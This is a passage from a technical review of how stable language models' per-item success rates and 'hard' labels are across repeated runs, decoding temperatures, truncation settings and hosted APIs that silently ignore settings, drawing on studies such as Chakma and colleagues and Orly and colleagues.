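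Chakma and colleagues gave 1,023 MATH prompts to Qwen2.5-0.5B and labelled a prompt hard if its observed frequency was at most 0.1. They then measured the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved copy of the model, a second time. To compare the two sets of hard prompts, $A$ and $B$, they used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of prompts in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

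Identical sets have a Jaccard similarity of 1, and sets with nothing in common have 0. The sets of prompts that the two passes labelled hard had a similarity of 0.798 with 32 attempts per prompt and 0.877 with 128. If two passes each label 292 prompts hard, as one evaluation with 128 attempts did, a similarity of 0.877 means that they share about 273 and that each has about 19 the other lacks. Only about 38 of the 1,023 prompts would then have changed label. The share of prompts that keep their label is higher than the Jaccard similarity because Jaccard similarity ignores the many prompts that both passes label "not hard".

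Most of what looked like an effect of training was sampling noise. Models trained separately with different random seeds had a similarity of 0.751 at 32 attempts, and resampling a single checkpoint reproduced about 81% of their disagreement.

The binomial distribution shows where the trouble lies. With 8 attempts, a prompt can only meet the threshold by having no successes at all. With 32 attempts it may have up to 3, and with 128 up to 12. An item with a given true rate therefore gets the label "hard" with these probabilities:

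| True success rate | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

More attempts make the label more reliable for items with success rates of 0.05 or 0.15, but an item right at the 0.10 cutoff has a nearly even chance of either label however many attempts the evaluator makes. It might succeed in 3 of 32 attempts on the first pass and 4 of 32 on the second. These frequencies, 0.094 and 0.125, agree well within binomial error, but the label changes because they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

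The two papers are compatible. Bay and Yearick found that rates hold steady between sessions, and Chakma and colleagues found that labels still change. A binomial model that gives every prompt a fixed success rate predicted the agreement between their two passes to within 0.004, so the label changes can be explained almost entirely without drift in the rates.

### How many attempts a label needs

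Chakma and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method for choosing the number of attempts. Let $q_N(p)$ be the probability that an item with success rate $p$ gets the label "hard" from $N$ attempts, as in the table above. Two independent passes both apply the label with probability $q_N(p)^2$, and at least one applies it with probability $2q_N(p)-q_N(p)^2$. Averaging both over the distribution $F$ of success rates in the dataset gives the predicted similarity:

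$$J_N = \frac{\int q_N(p)^2\,dF(p)}{\int \left[2q_N(p)-q_N(p)^2\right]dF(p)}$$

Chakma and colleagues estimated $F$ by searching for the distribution of rates that made the observed counts most likely, without assuming a particular shape such as a Beta distribution. Using the observed frequencies as $F$ would make the labels look more stable than they are, because the frequencies are more spread out than the underlying rates.

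| Attempts per prompt | Predicted similarity | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.632 | |
| 16 | 0.727 | |
| 32 | 0.800 | 0.798 |
| 40 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| 64 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| 128 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| 242 | 0.90 | |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | |

The rows for 40 and 64 attempts are the real test, because Chakma and colleagues froze and timestamped those two predictions before generating any of the 212,784 responses needed to check them. Both measurements fell inside the intervals set in advance (0.770 to 0.853 and 0.798 to 0.879), but each was about 0.03 above the point prediction. The intervals are fairly wide, so this is decent but not strong support. A simpler model that gave every prompt the same success rate did far worse on the earlier measurements, missing them by 0.19 to 0.53.

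The last two rows extrapolate beyond the 128 attempts per prompt used to estimate $F$. They depend on how many prompts have rates very close to 0.1, which 128 attempts can't resolve, so 2,111 is best read as "thousands". The general pattern is more trustworthy. High agreement takes many attempts because the band of doubtful items around the threshold narrows only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The number of attempts needed also increases with the number of items near the threshold, so a benchmark with few such items would need far fewer.

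With small samples, extra attempts can lower the agreement. The model predicts a similarity of 0.742 for 10 attempts but 0.723 for 19. In both cases a hard prompt can have at most one success. One success is a frequency of 0.10 with 10 attempts but 0.053 with 19, so the rule is in effect stricter with 19.

### Combining labels from several runs

One way to deal with noisy labels is to collect several and keep only the items on which they agree. Chen, He and Zhao used a similar rule. They trained with five random seeds and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly at least once during training in every run. When Chakma and colleagues applied that rule to their fixed list of 292 hard candidates, 74 prompts were left. When they instead kept every prompt answered correctly in at least one of the five runs, 228 were left, about three times as many. Using any single run left between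 145 and 150, so the size of the set depended much more on the rule than on the seed.

The published rule also gets worse as runs are added. A prompt stays in the set only if, in every run, the model fails it often enough for it to count as hard but solves it at least once. Each additional run is another chance to break one of these conditions, and with enough runs no prompt would be left. A lack of reward during training also doesn't show that the model can't solve a prompt. The model solved 116 of the 218 removed prompts at least once in 128 later attempts.

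Pooling all the attempts before applying the threshold gives more repeatable labels than requiring separate blocks to match. Chakma and colleagues compared one pass of 128 attempts with four blocks of 32, where a prompt had to be labeled hard in all four blocks. Both methods used the same number of attempts and the same effective threshold, but the similarity between repeated measurements was 0.877 for the pooled version and 0.791 for the unanimous one. The pooled version is more repeatable because a prompt with a true rate of 0.05 is labeled hard 99% of the time with 128 pooled attempts, but only about 74% of the time in all four blocks (see the earlier table).

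A finding about a group of prompts can hold even when it is uncertain which prompts belong to the group. In the new training runs, the prompts that Chen, He and Zhao had called unlearnable improved at roughly a third of the rate of those they had called learnable, so "unlearnable" is an overstatement. The proposed explanation had weaker support. It relied on gradients, the parameter changes that training on a prompt would produce, being less alike among the hard prompts than among the easy ones. But each gradient was an average over correct attempts, and hard prompts had a median of only 8 correct attempts in 200, against 65 for easy prompts. Using equal numbers of correct attempts reduced the ratio of the easy prompts' gradient similarity to the hard prompts' from 2.3 to 1.5. However, this comparison left out the hardest prompts, which had too few correct attempts to match.

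Unstable labels may do little harm when they are used only to select training data. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two selection rules, one of which removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. Accuracy on held-out problems differed by less than one point. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so it can't rule out an effect, but it suggests that any effect is modest. Claiming that a particular prompt is hard requires a more reliable label than rough filtering does.

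### The answer-length limit

A limit on answer length can also change which items look hard, because it lowers some items' success rates. Chakma and colleagues had allowed 1,024 tokens, while the original training scripts allowed 5,120, so they repeated the evaluation of all 1,023 prompts at the higher limit, with 128 attempts each. The share of answers cut off fell from 9.6% to 3.2%. The sets of hard prompts under the two limits had a similarity of 0.898, slightly above the 0.877 for two passes under the same limit, so changing the limit altered the labels no more than repeating the measurement did.

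The result holds for that model on those prompts. When Chakma and colleagues tried the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B with a tight limit, 79% of its attempts had no answer the grader could extract, and two-thirds of the prompts were labeled hard. They rightly refused to count this as evidence about difficulty. The labels would probably have been reasonably consistent if the test were repeated, but they would mostly have reflected which prompts led to long answers.

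### Solving an item every time

A model with steady success rates can still be unreliable. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models LeetCode's 100 newest free programming problems. Each model tried each problem five times with each of two prompts, mostly at temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.9. For each model, they reported the share of all attempts that passed and the share of problems that passed all five times. They call the second figure retry-free coverage, because a user wouldn't need to retry those problems.

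Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, at 17.8 points. It passed 53.8% of its attempts but solved only 36.0% of the problems every time. Of its 269 successes in 500 attempts (five per problem), 180 came from the 36 problems it always solved. The other 89 came from problems with at most four successes each, so at least 23 of the 100 problems had both passes and failures.

As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary binomial variation would produce a gap like this even if nothing changed between runs. An item with a fixed success rate of 0.7 succeeds five times in a row with probability $0.7^5$, or about 0.17. The gap comes only from items with rates between 0 and 1. Qwen-Turbo's gap on the same prompt was only 2.4 points (34.4% against 32.0%) because it solved most problems either always or never. Zhou and colleagues' contribution is measuring the gap for particular models, since its size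 can't be worked out from an average score.

They also point out that the two measures can rank models differently. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of attempts and GPT-4.1-mini passed 58.4%, but GPT-4.1 passed every attempt on 47.5% of problems, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1-mini. I wouldn't read much into this, because a difference of two or three problems in a hundred could easily be chance. A share of 47.5% also isn't possible with exactly 100 problems, so at least one result is probably missing.

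### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different responses to the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature set to 0 and the random seed fixed. On some tasks, the accuracy of the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points.

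The variation was much larger for single items. On 100 college mathematics questions, Mixtral-8x7B answered 75 correctly in at least one run but only 3 correctly in all ten, so it got 72 right in some runs and wrong in others. GPT-4o had 44 such questions on the same test. On an easier task, 250 questions about whether a path returns to its start, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, though the full text matched for only 46%. Longer outputs tended to be less stable, presumably because they offer more places for two runs to diverge. All five models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the cause of the variation is still relevant.

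When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without speed optimisations, they got identical results every time. This suggested that the variation came from how providers serve models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the mechanism.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines shows that the variation isn't mainly caused by the parallel parts of graphics processors, which many engineers blamed because the parts finish in an unpredictable order and might therefore add numbers in a different order each time. The same matrix multiplication,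 repeated 1,000 times on the same processor, gave exactly the same result every time, and the operations a language model uses to produce text generally avoid the kind of addition that depends on which part finishes first.

The order of additions does depend on the batch size, however. A server processes requests from several users together, and the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches to keep the hardware busy. The batch size depends on how many requests arrive at once, which no single user can see or control. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at different times. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that is enough to change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

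The remedy is to make three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a test summarised in lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs without this fix and one with it. The fix slows the model down. One job took 42 seconds with it and 26 without, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an OpenAI developer forum thread about the post. Researchers who run their own models can also avoid the problem by processing one request at a time, as *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a comparison of inference software, does.

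These rounding effects probably affect success rates most at temperature zero. At ordinary temperatures, a tiny change in the logits changes the token probabilities only slightly, so the total probability of a correct answer should hardly change. Under greedy decoding, the same change can alter which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. An item's greedy success rate on a shared server can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a single greedy run can't show whether it is 0, 1 or something in between.

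The result of a single attempt is more repeatable at temperature 0 than at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) labeled whether Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, and compared the label from one attempt with the label from five. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures somewhat overstate repeatability, because the single attempt is also one of the five.

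### Hosted models that refuse or ignore settings

Repeating a measurement under the same settings requires knowing what the settings were, which is getting harder with hosted models. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models and found that 33 offered no control over temperature. Some of these returned an error when given a temperature, while others accepted the value and ignored it. Another 25 models took no random seed.

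Some services ignore a temperature setting without returning an error, so a researcher may not know that it had no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tests language models on a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's own API rejects requests that set a temperature for its reasoning models. When the same request was sent through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, it returned a normal answer without a warning, and the model used its internal default. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting a temperature for its reasoning model causes no error and has no effect.

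A paper can state a temperature that some of its models never used. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested temperature 0.5 for every model, but notes that GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2 accept only 1.0, that Kimi-K2.5 has a fixed temperature, and that the gateway doesn't report which value it applied. In the LeetCode study, o4-mini accepted neither a temperature nor a top-p value, and Zhou and colleagues warn that its apparent consistency might only reflect sampling with little randomness.

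Silently ignored settings could also produce a false finding about level stability. Suppose a researcher measures an item at "temperature 0.2" and "temperature 1.0" through a gateway that discards both values. The two success rates will agree within binomial error, and the researcher may conclude that temperature doesn't affect the item, even though the experiment only measured repeatability. Sending one prompt many times at "temperature zero" is a useful check. If the outputs vary as much as they do at the default, the setting probably isn't working, though a little variation could come from batching.

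*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, estimated the temperatures of hosted models from how often each repeated its own answer, because its software gave no access to temperature or seed. The study measured how often a locally run model repeated itself at various known temperatures, then used that curve to estimate temperatures of about 0.85, 0.56 and 0.47 for the hosted models. This method assumes that different models repeat themselves equally often at the same temperature, which the study couldn't check. A hosted model that was more certain of its answers than the local one would repeat them more often, so its estimated temperature would be too low. The estimates are good evidence that the models weren't decoding greedily, but weak evidence of their actual temperatures.

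Missing seeds are less of a problem, because a seed only helps to reproduce a particular attempt. Estimating a success rate requires many different attempts, which leaving the seed unset provides. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how stable models' reasoning is, notes that most of the providers it used don't offer a seed, and that an accepted seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs when the provider changes its infrastructure.

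Models can give repeatable results even when users cannot change their settings. Dai and Fan measured how many identical items a model can count before it usually gets the total wrong. For nine models without temperature control, they repeated the part of the test around that limit five times, and the standard deviation of the limit was between 0.7% and 6% of its value. They also repeated the full test, which starts from short lists, on two models, and the results varied more, by 5% and 12%. A researcher can therefore check whether such a model's results repeat, but the success rates describe only the settings the provider chose, and the provider may change those settings without notice.

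## Why decoding settings change an item's success rate

Temperature changes how much more likely the top token is than the others, but never which token is most likely. The size of this change depends on how many plausible alternatives there are and how close their probabilities are to the top token's. Items differ in both respects, so the same change of temperature can lower one item's success rate much more than another's.

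### One decisive token

Suppose that a single token decides whether an attempt succeeds, and that the correct token leads each of $m$ equally likely wrong tokens by $\Delta$ logits. The softmax then gives the success rate

$$s(T) = \frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

On item C, the correct token leads a single rival by 0.5 logits. On item D, it leads 50 rivals by 2.5 logits each.

| Temperature | Success rate on C | Success rate on D |
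|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

D is easier than the other item at temperature 0.25 but much harder at temperature 1. At 0.25, each of D's 50 rival tokens is only 0.00005 times as likely as the correct token, so together they have little effect. At 1, each is 0.08 times as likely, and together they are about four times as likely as the correct token. The correct token is the most likely single token on both items at every temperature.

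Rewriting the formula in terms of the odds of success shows when two such items change places:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\Delta}{T} - \ln m$$

The lead matters most at low temperatures, where $\Delta/T$ is large, and the number of rivals matters most at high temperatures. C and D have equal success rates when $T = (2.5-0.5)/(\ln 50 - \ln 1)$, or about 0.51. The success rates of two such items can cross only if the item with the larger lead also has more rivals. Otherwise, one item is at least as hard as the other at every temperature.

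In practice, the incorrect tokens have unequal logits. At low temperatures, the one with the highest logit gets nearly all of the probability that the correct token doesn't have, and the others have a significant combined share only as the temperature rises. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2025) use this effect in *Reward-Weighted Sampling* for masked diffusion models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order and usually start where they are most confident. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can change which position the model fills first without changing the most likely token at each position.

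A more general result covers any set of logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, work with the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$ and show that the logarithm of the softmax denominator changes with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. For a correct token with logit $z^*$, it follows that

$$\frac{d \ln s}{d\beta} = z^* - \mathbb{E}[z]$$

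Raising the temperature therefore lowers the success rate whenever the correct token's logit, $z^*$, is above the average. This is always true if the correct token is the most likely one. If a wrong token is more likely, the average is close to that token's logit at low temperatures, so raising the temperature at first increases the success rate. The average falls steadily as the temperature rises, and once it drops below $z^*$, any further increase lowers the success rate, so the success rate of such an item has exactly one peak.

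For example, suppose the top-ranked token is wrong, the correct token is 1 logit behind it, and 1,000 other wrong tokens are each 8 logits behind it. The success rate is 0.02 at temperature 0.25, 0.12 at 0.5, 0.22 at 1 and 0.03 at 2. An evaluator who measured only at 0.25 and 2 would wrongly conclude that temperature hardly affects this item.

### Long tails and truncation

Truncation can reverse most of the drop that temperature causes in item D's success rate. At temperature 1, top-k with $k=2$ keeps only the correct token and one rival, so D's success rate rises from 0.20 to $1/(1+e^{-2.5})$, or 0.92. C has only two tokens, so its rate stays at 0.62. This makes D the easier item again, even though the temperature hasn't changed.

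Top-p helps D much less. With $p=0.9$ at temperature 1, the decoder keeps 44 of the 50 rivals to reach a total probability of 0.9, and the success rate is only 0.22. A cutoff based on total probability removes few tokens when the wrong ones are numerous and equally likely.

People usually truncate because they assume that only a few tokens are sensible at each step and that the model's probabilities for the rest are mostly noise. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard top-k follows from one formalization of this assumption. The assumption fails when an item's correct token ranks low. If two wrong tokens rank above it, top-k with $k=2$ removes it, and the success rate is 0 at every temperature.

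A long tail of wrong tokens makes an item sensitive to both temperature and truncation because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, every token's logit enters the softmax denominator. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) uses a toy vocabulary with 10 acceptable tokens and 30,000 unacceptable ones about 10 logits lower. The table below shows the chance of drawing an unacceptable token at different temperatures if the 10 acceptable tokens have equal logits. The last column shows the chance if there is instead a single wrong token that is as likely at temperature 1 as the 30,000 combined.

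| Temperature | 30,000 distant wrong tokens | One close wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The two kinds of error look identical at temperature 1. Truncation can remove almost all errors of the first kind, but removing the second kind requires a cutoff strict enough to exclude every unacceptable token.

### From one token to a whole answer

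Most answers consist of many tokens, so a small change in the probability of error on each token can greatly change the success rate. If an answer needs 200 particular tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.999, the success rate is $0.999^{200}$, or 0.82. If a higher temperature lowers that probability to 0.995, the success rate falls to 0.37, less than half of what it was.

The temperature increase needed for this depends on how probability is spread over the wrong tokens. The temperature must rise from 1 to about 1.30 if each error comes from a single competing token, but only to 1.10 if it could be any of 30,000 equally unlikely tokens.

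The calculation is a version of a well-known argument that language models must fail at long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to Yann LeCun. If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, only about 37% of 100-token outputs would be free of errors, and that share would shrink exponentially with length. The argument assumes that every token is necessary, that errors are independent and that no error can be undone. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the last assumption explicit in its analysis of long outputs, by requiring that later tokens never bring a wrong sequence closer to the right one.

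Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, particularly when they reason at length before answering. In the example with 0.995 per token, correcting half of the errors would raise the success rate from 0.37 to 0.61. Many tokens also have acceptable alternatives. A proof can begin with "Suppose" or "Let", and a program can use different variable names, so the number of tokens that must match exactly is usually well below the length of the answer.

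Arbuzov and colleagues propose treating a small group of key tokens separately from the rest, and cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only 18 of the 200 tokens mattered, the change from 0.999 to 0.995 would lower the success rate only from 0.98 to 0.91. But a token can depend on distant context without deciding whether an answer is correct, and key tokens probably have higher error rates than the others. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

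More direct evidence that a few tokens can decide an answer comes from stopping an answer after a given token, letting the model finish it many times, and counting the correct completions. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls a token "pivotal" if this success probability changes sharply there, and *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies tokens where it drops. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) ran 64 completions from each token of incorrect mathematical solutions and looked for points after which none succeeded. In one example, making the model write "paid" at that point instead made a correct answer much more likely. The success probability of every failed attempt must reach zero somewhere, even if it declines gradually, so sharp drops are better evidence. They suggest that the one-token model is a reasonable approximation for some items, although it is clearly too simple for others.

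Errors can also compound faster than the product implies. An unlikely token becomes part of the text the model reads at the next step and may make the next distribution worse. Du and colleagues tested this by measuring how spread out a model's token probabilities were at different temperatures. When the model wrote freely, the spread rose slowly and then jumped. When they made it reproduce its own greedy answer and applied the same high temperatures to the probabilities, the spread stayed low, so most of the jump must have come from the text the model had already written. They also simulated this process, assuming that each bad token makes another more likely and each good token makes recovery more likely. In the simulation, the share of bad tokens climbs steeply beyond a certain temperature.

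Applying temperature at each token also has a different effect from applying it to the probabilities of complete responses, which Mattei and Loureiro note would be impractical because there are too many of them. Suppose a model starts with X 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten wrong endings. The other 40% of the time, it starts with Y, which has only one ending, and that ending is correct. At temperature 1, the correct response has a probability of 0.40, and each wrong one has a probability of 0.06. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to complete responses would raise the success rate to 0.82. Applying it at each token, as decoders do, makes X more likely and lowers the success rate to 0.31.

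### The limits at zero and high temperature

As the temperature approaches zero, the last example's success rate falls to 0, even though the correct response is the most likely one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that greedy decoding maximises the probability of each step, not of the whole response. Truly deterministic greedy decoding produces the same response every time, so an item's success rate is 1 if that response is correct and 0 otherwise.

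An item that fails under greedy decoding can therefore have a high success rate under sampling. Suppose the most likely first token has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, while three others, with 0.2 each, lead to correct solutions by different methods. Greedy decoding always fails, but sampling at temperature 1 succeeds 60% of the time. When the wrong token is barely ahead, even a very low temperature can raise the success rate substantially. If the wrong token leads a single correct token by 0.02 logits, the success rate is 0% under greedy decoding and 45% at temperature 0.1. Orly and colleagues describe a common group of easy questions that the model gets wrong at temperature 0 but solves most often at temperatures just above 0.

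A model can fail under greedy decoding for reasons that have little to do with its ability. *Scrouting* (2026) tested a model that searches a code repository for the files relevant to a task and then reports them. On 450 tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.31 with one sample at temperature 0.9. The sampled model did better because it made a report on 72% of tasks instead of 21%, even though the quality of its reports fell from 0.52 to 0.43. These are averages over tasks, so they don't show how many of the tasks that failed under greedy decoding had high success rates under sampling.

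The opposite error is also possible. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) gives the example of a three-option question where the model assigns 40% to the correct answer and 30% to each of the others. Greedy decoding always selects the correct answer, but sampling at temperature 1 selects a wrong one 60% of the time.

Moving away from greedy decoding can thus only lower the success rate of items that greedy decoding solves and only raise the rate of items it misses. Whether the benchmark average rises or falls depends on the task. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) examined questions about images, many with one-word answers. On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 83.1% with greedy decoding and at most 79.7% with η-sampling, a truncation method. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023) also found that greedy decoding gave Llama-2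 7B its best average. At temperature 0.9, however, 1,205 of the 1,695 test cases had at least one pass and one failure in 32 attempts.

A very high temperature makes all the available tokens almost equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of drawing one particular token approaches 0.00001, and the chance of writing a correct answer of any length is practically zero. If the set-up restricts the choice, the success rate falls only to the guessing rate. For example, a model that must output one of four letters ends up at 0.25. With top-k sampling at $k=2$, items C and D would both have a success rate of 0.5, because each would have two tokens left. Their success rates would then no longer show any difference in difficulty, though a benchmark average of 50% might look reasonable.

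### Whether real items cross

The derivation proves that changing temperature or truncation can reverse the order of two items. It can't show how often this happens on a real benchmark, which depends on how leads and tails vary from item to item. If the items with the largest leads tend to have the fewest serious rivals, most pairs will keep their order. Reversals will also be rare if nearly every decisive token has a very large lead. A correct token that is 7 logits ahead of a single rival has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1 and still 0.97 at temperature 2.

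Grover suggests that large leads explain why temperature had little effect on two instruction-tuned models solving short arithmetic problems. Between greedy decoding and temperature 1, Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy went from 30.4% to 30.3% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 11.7% to 12.1%. OLMoE-7B, which had no instruction tuning, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. The explanation is plausible, but Grover doesn't report success rates for individual items, so gains on some could have cancelled losses on others. Checking this would require repeated attempts at each item at several temperatures.

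## Experiments that vary temperature and follow each item

Orly and colleagues measured per-item success rates at a range of temperatures for four open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Mistral 7B Instruct. They took items from LiveCodeBench (programming problems, graded with unit tests), MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH benchmark) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what one character thinks another believes). They typically sampled 1,500 attempts per item, or around 10,000 for the harder programming problems, at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. They sampled about 100 million attempts on LiveCodeBench from Qwen3-8B alone.

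With 1,500 attempts, a success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.013, so a difference of five percentage points between two temperatures is unlikely to be chance. However, the results mostly describe models that answer without a long reasoning phase. On MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, Orly and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models and made GPT-OSS-20B begin with its final answer. None of their models has more than about 20 billion parameters, so they call for tests on state-of-the-art systems.

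Success rates near zero were the hardest to measure. One success in 1,500 attempts gives an observed frequency of 0.0007, but the one-standard-error Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.0022. Orly and colleagues accounted for this asymmetry when they fitted a smooth curve to each item's frequencies, penalizing a curve less for passing above a rare-success point than for passing equally far below it. The curves were still erratic for the hardest items, so the researchers dropped every item whose fitted rate stayed below 0.001 at all temperatures.

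After this exclusion, 766 of the 975 LiveCodeBench problems remained for GPT-OSS-20B and 646 for Qwen3-8B, but only 359 for Mistral. On Hi-ToM, Orly and colleagues also kept only the questions that the model solved less than 30% of the time at its best temperature in a preliminary run. The Hi-ToM results therefore describe questions that the model usually gets wrong.

### Two shapes of temperature profile

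Nearly all the temperature profiles had one of two shapes. If greedy decoding solves an item, the item's success rate starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. If greedy decoding fails, the rate starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls. The limits at zero and high temperature determine the ends of these curves, so the main finding is that there is only one peak.

For an item that depends on one token, the softmax formula guarantees that the success rate has a single peak as temperature varies. An item with a longer answer could have two peaks, for example if one solution method worked best at temperature 0.3 and another at 1.2. Orly and colleagues report that a negligible fraction of items departed from the two shapes, mostly by amounts they couldn't clearly distinguish from sampling error. Curves with one peak agree well with the measured frequencies, which supports this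 finding. The shape of the fitted curves is not independent evidence, because the fitting procedure forces every curve to have a single peak.

Harder items usually peaked at higher temperatures. Orly and colleagues grouped items by difficulty and averaged the peak temperatures in each group, leaving out items that peaked at 0.1 or below. On MATH-500, the average rose from 0.74 among the easier items to 0.90 among the harder ones for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.49 to 0.70 for Mistral, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. On Hi-ToM, it rose for all four models, including from 1.89 to 3.19 for Qwen3-8B.

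Guessing probably explains part of the Hi-ToM result. Each question has 15 options, and the grader takes the first valid option in the output. At a low temperature, a model may choose the same wrong option on nearly every attempt. At a high temperature, its choices vary more, and purely random choices would be right about 7% of the time. Random guessing can therefore raise the success rate on a question that the model almost always gets wrong, even if the model reasons no better at temperature 3.

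### Hardness and the efficient range

Orly and colleagues convert each success rate into a number of attempts, which they call hardness. For an item with success rate $P_q(\tau)$ at temperature $\tau$, it is

$$H_q(\tau) = -\frac{1}{\ln(1-P_q(\tau))}$$

An item with hardness $H$ has a $1-1/e$, or about 63%, chance of at least one success in $H$ attempts. A success rate of 0.5 gives a hardness of 1.4, a rate of 0.1 gives 9.5, and a rate of 0.01 gives 99.5. For low rates, hardness is close to one divided by the rate.

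Hardness, like the success rate, changes with temperature, so Orly and colleagues summarize each item by its lowest hardness at any temperature. An ordinary benchmark run doesn't measure this overall hardness, because the run uses one temperature for all items. Overall hardness also can't distinguish between items that greedy decoding solves. One such item might have a success rate of 0.9 at temperature 1 and another 0.2, yet both have an overall hardness of practically zero.

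The efficient range of an item is the set of temperatures at which its success rate is at least half its peak:

$$E_q = \left\{\tau \ge 0 : P_q(\tau) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\tau'} P_q(\tau')\right\}$$

If an item's success rate peaks at 0.08, its efficient range covers all temperatures where the rate is at least 0.04. Harder items tended to have narrower ranges for every model on every benchmark. Orly and colleagues fitted a line to range width against the logarithm of hardness, so the slope gives the change in width for each tenfold increase in hardness. On MATH-500, the range narrowed by 0.39 temperature units per tenfold increase for Qwen3-8B and by 0.05 for Mistral. On Hi-ToM, the narrowing ranged from 0.09 units for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.75 for Qwen3-8B.

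The logarithmic trend fits some of these cases much better than others. Hardness accounted for 77% of the variation in range width for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 but only 2% for Mistral, so how hard an item is for Mistral barely predicts how sensitive it is to temperature.

Orly and colleagues also grouped items by difficulty and asked how many in each group could share one efficient temperature. In the easiest MATH-500 group, a single temperature was efficient for every item. For each model, the share was lowest in one of the two hardest groups, where it was between a third and two thirds. These shares are rough because those groups probably contained only a few items. In each Hi-ToM group, a single temperature was efficient for at least 83% of the items.

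A wide efficient range does not imply level stability, because an item's success rate can fall from 0.90 to 0.45, or double from 0.02 to 0.04, within its range. Wide, overlapping ranges mean that one temperature is tolerable for many items, which is the question Orly and colleagues set out to answer. But an item's success rate at that temperature may be half of what it would be at another.

### What a flat average hides

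Qwen3-8B's average success rate on LiveCodeBench barely changed between temperatures 0.1 and 1.0. The table shows the average success rates at the two temperatures alongside coverage, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Orly and colleagues calculated all of these figures from the fitted profiles.

| Model | Average rate, T = 0.1 | Average rate, T = 1.0 | Coverage in 256 attempts, T = 0.1 | Coverage in 256 attempts, T = 1.0 |
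|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.344 | 0.402 | 0.784 | 0.942 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.349 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.573 | 0.742 | 0.933 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.261 | 0.689 |

For Qwen3-8B, the average success rate fell by about one point while coverage rose by 19 points. No single problem can add more than 1/646 to coverage, so at least 19% of the 646 problems must have had a higher success rate at temperature 1.0. Because the average fell, other problems must have had a lower one. By the same reasoning, at least 47% of the problems improved for Mistral, even though its average fell from 0.178 to 0.143.

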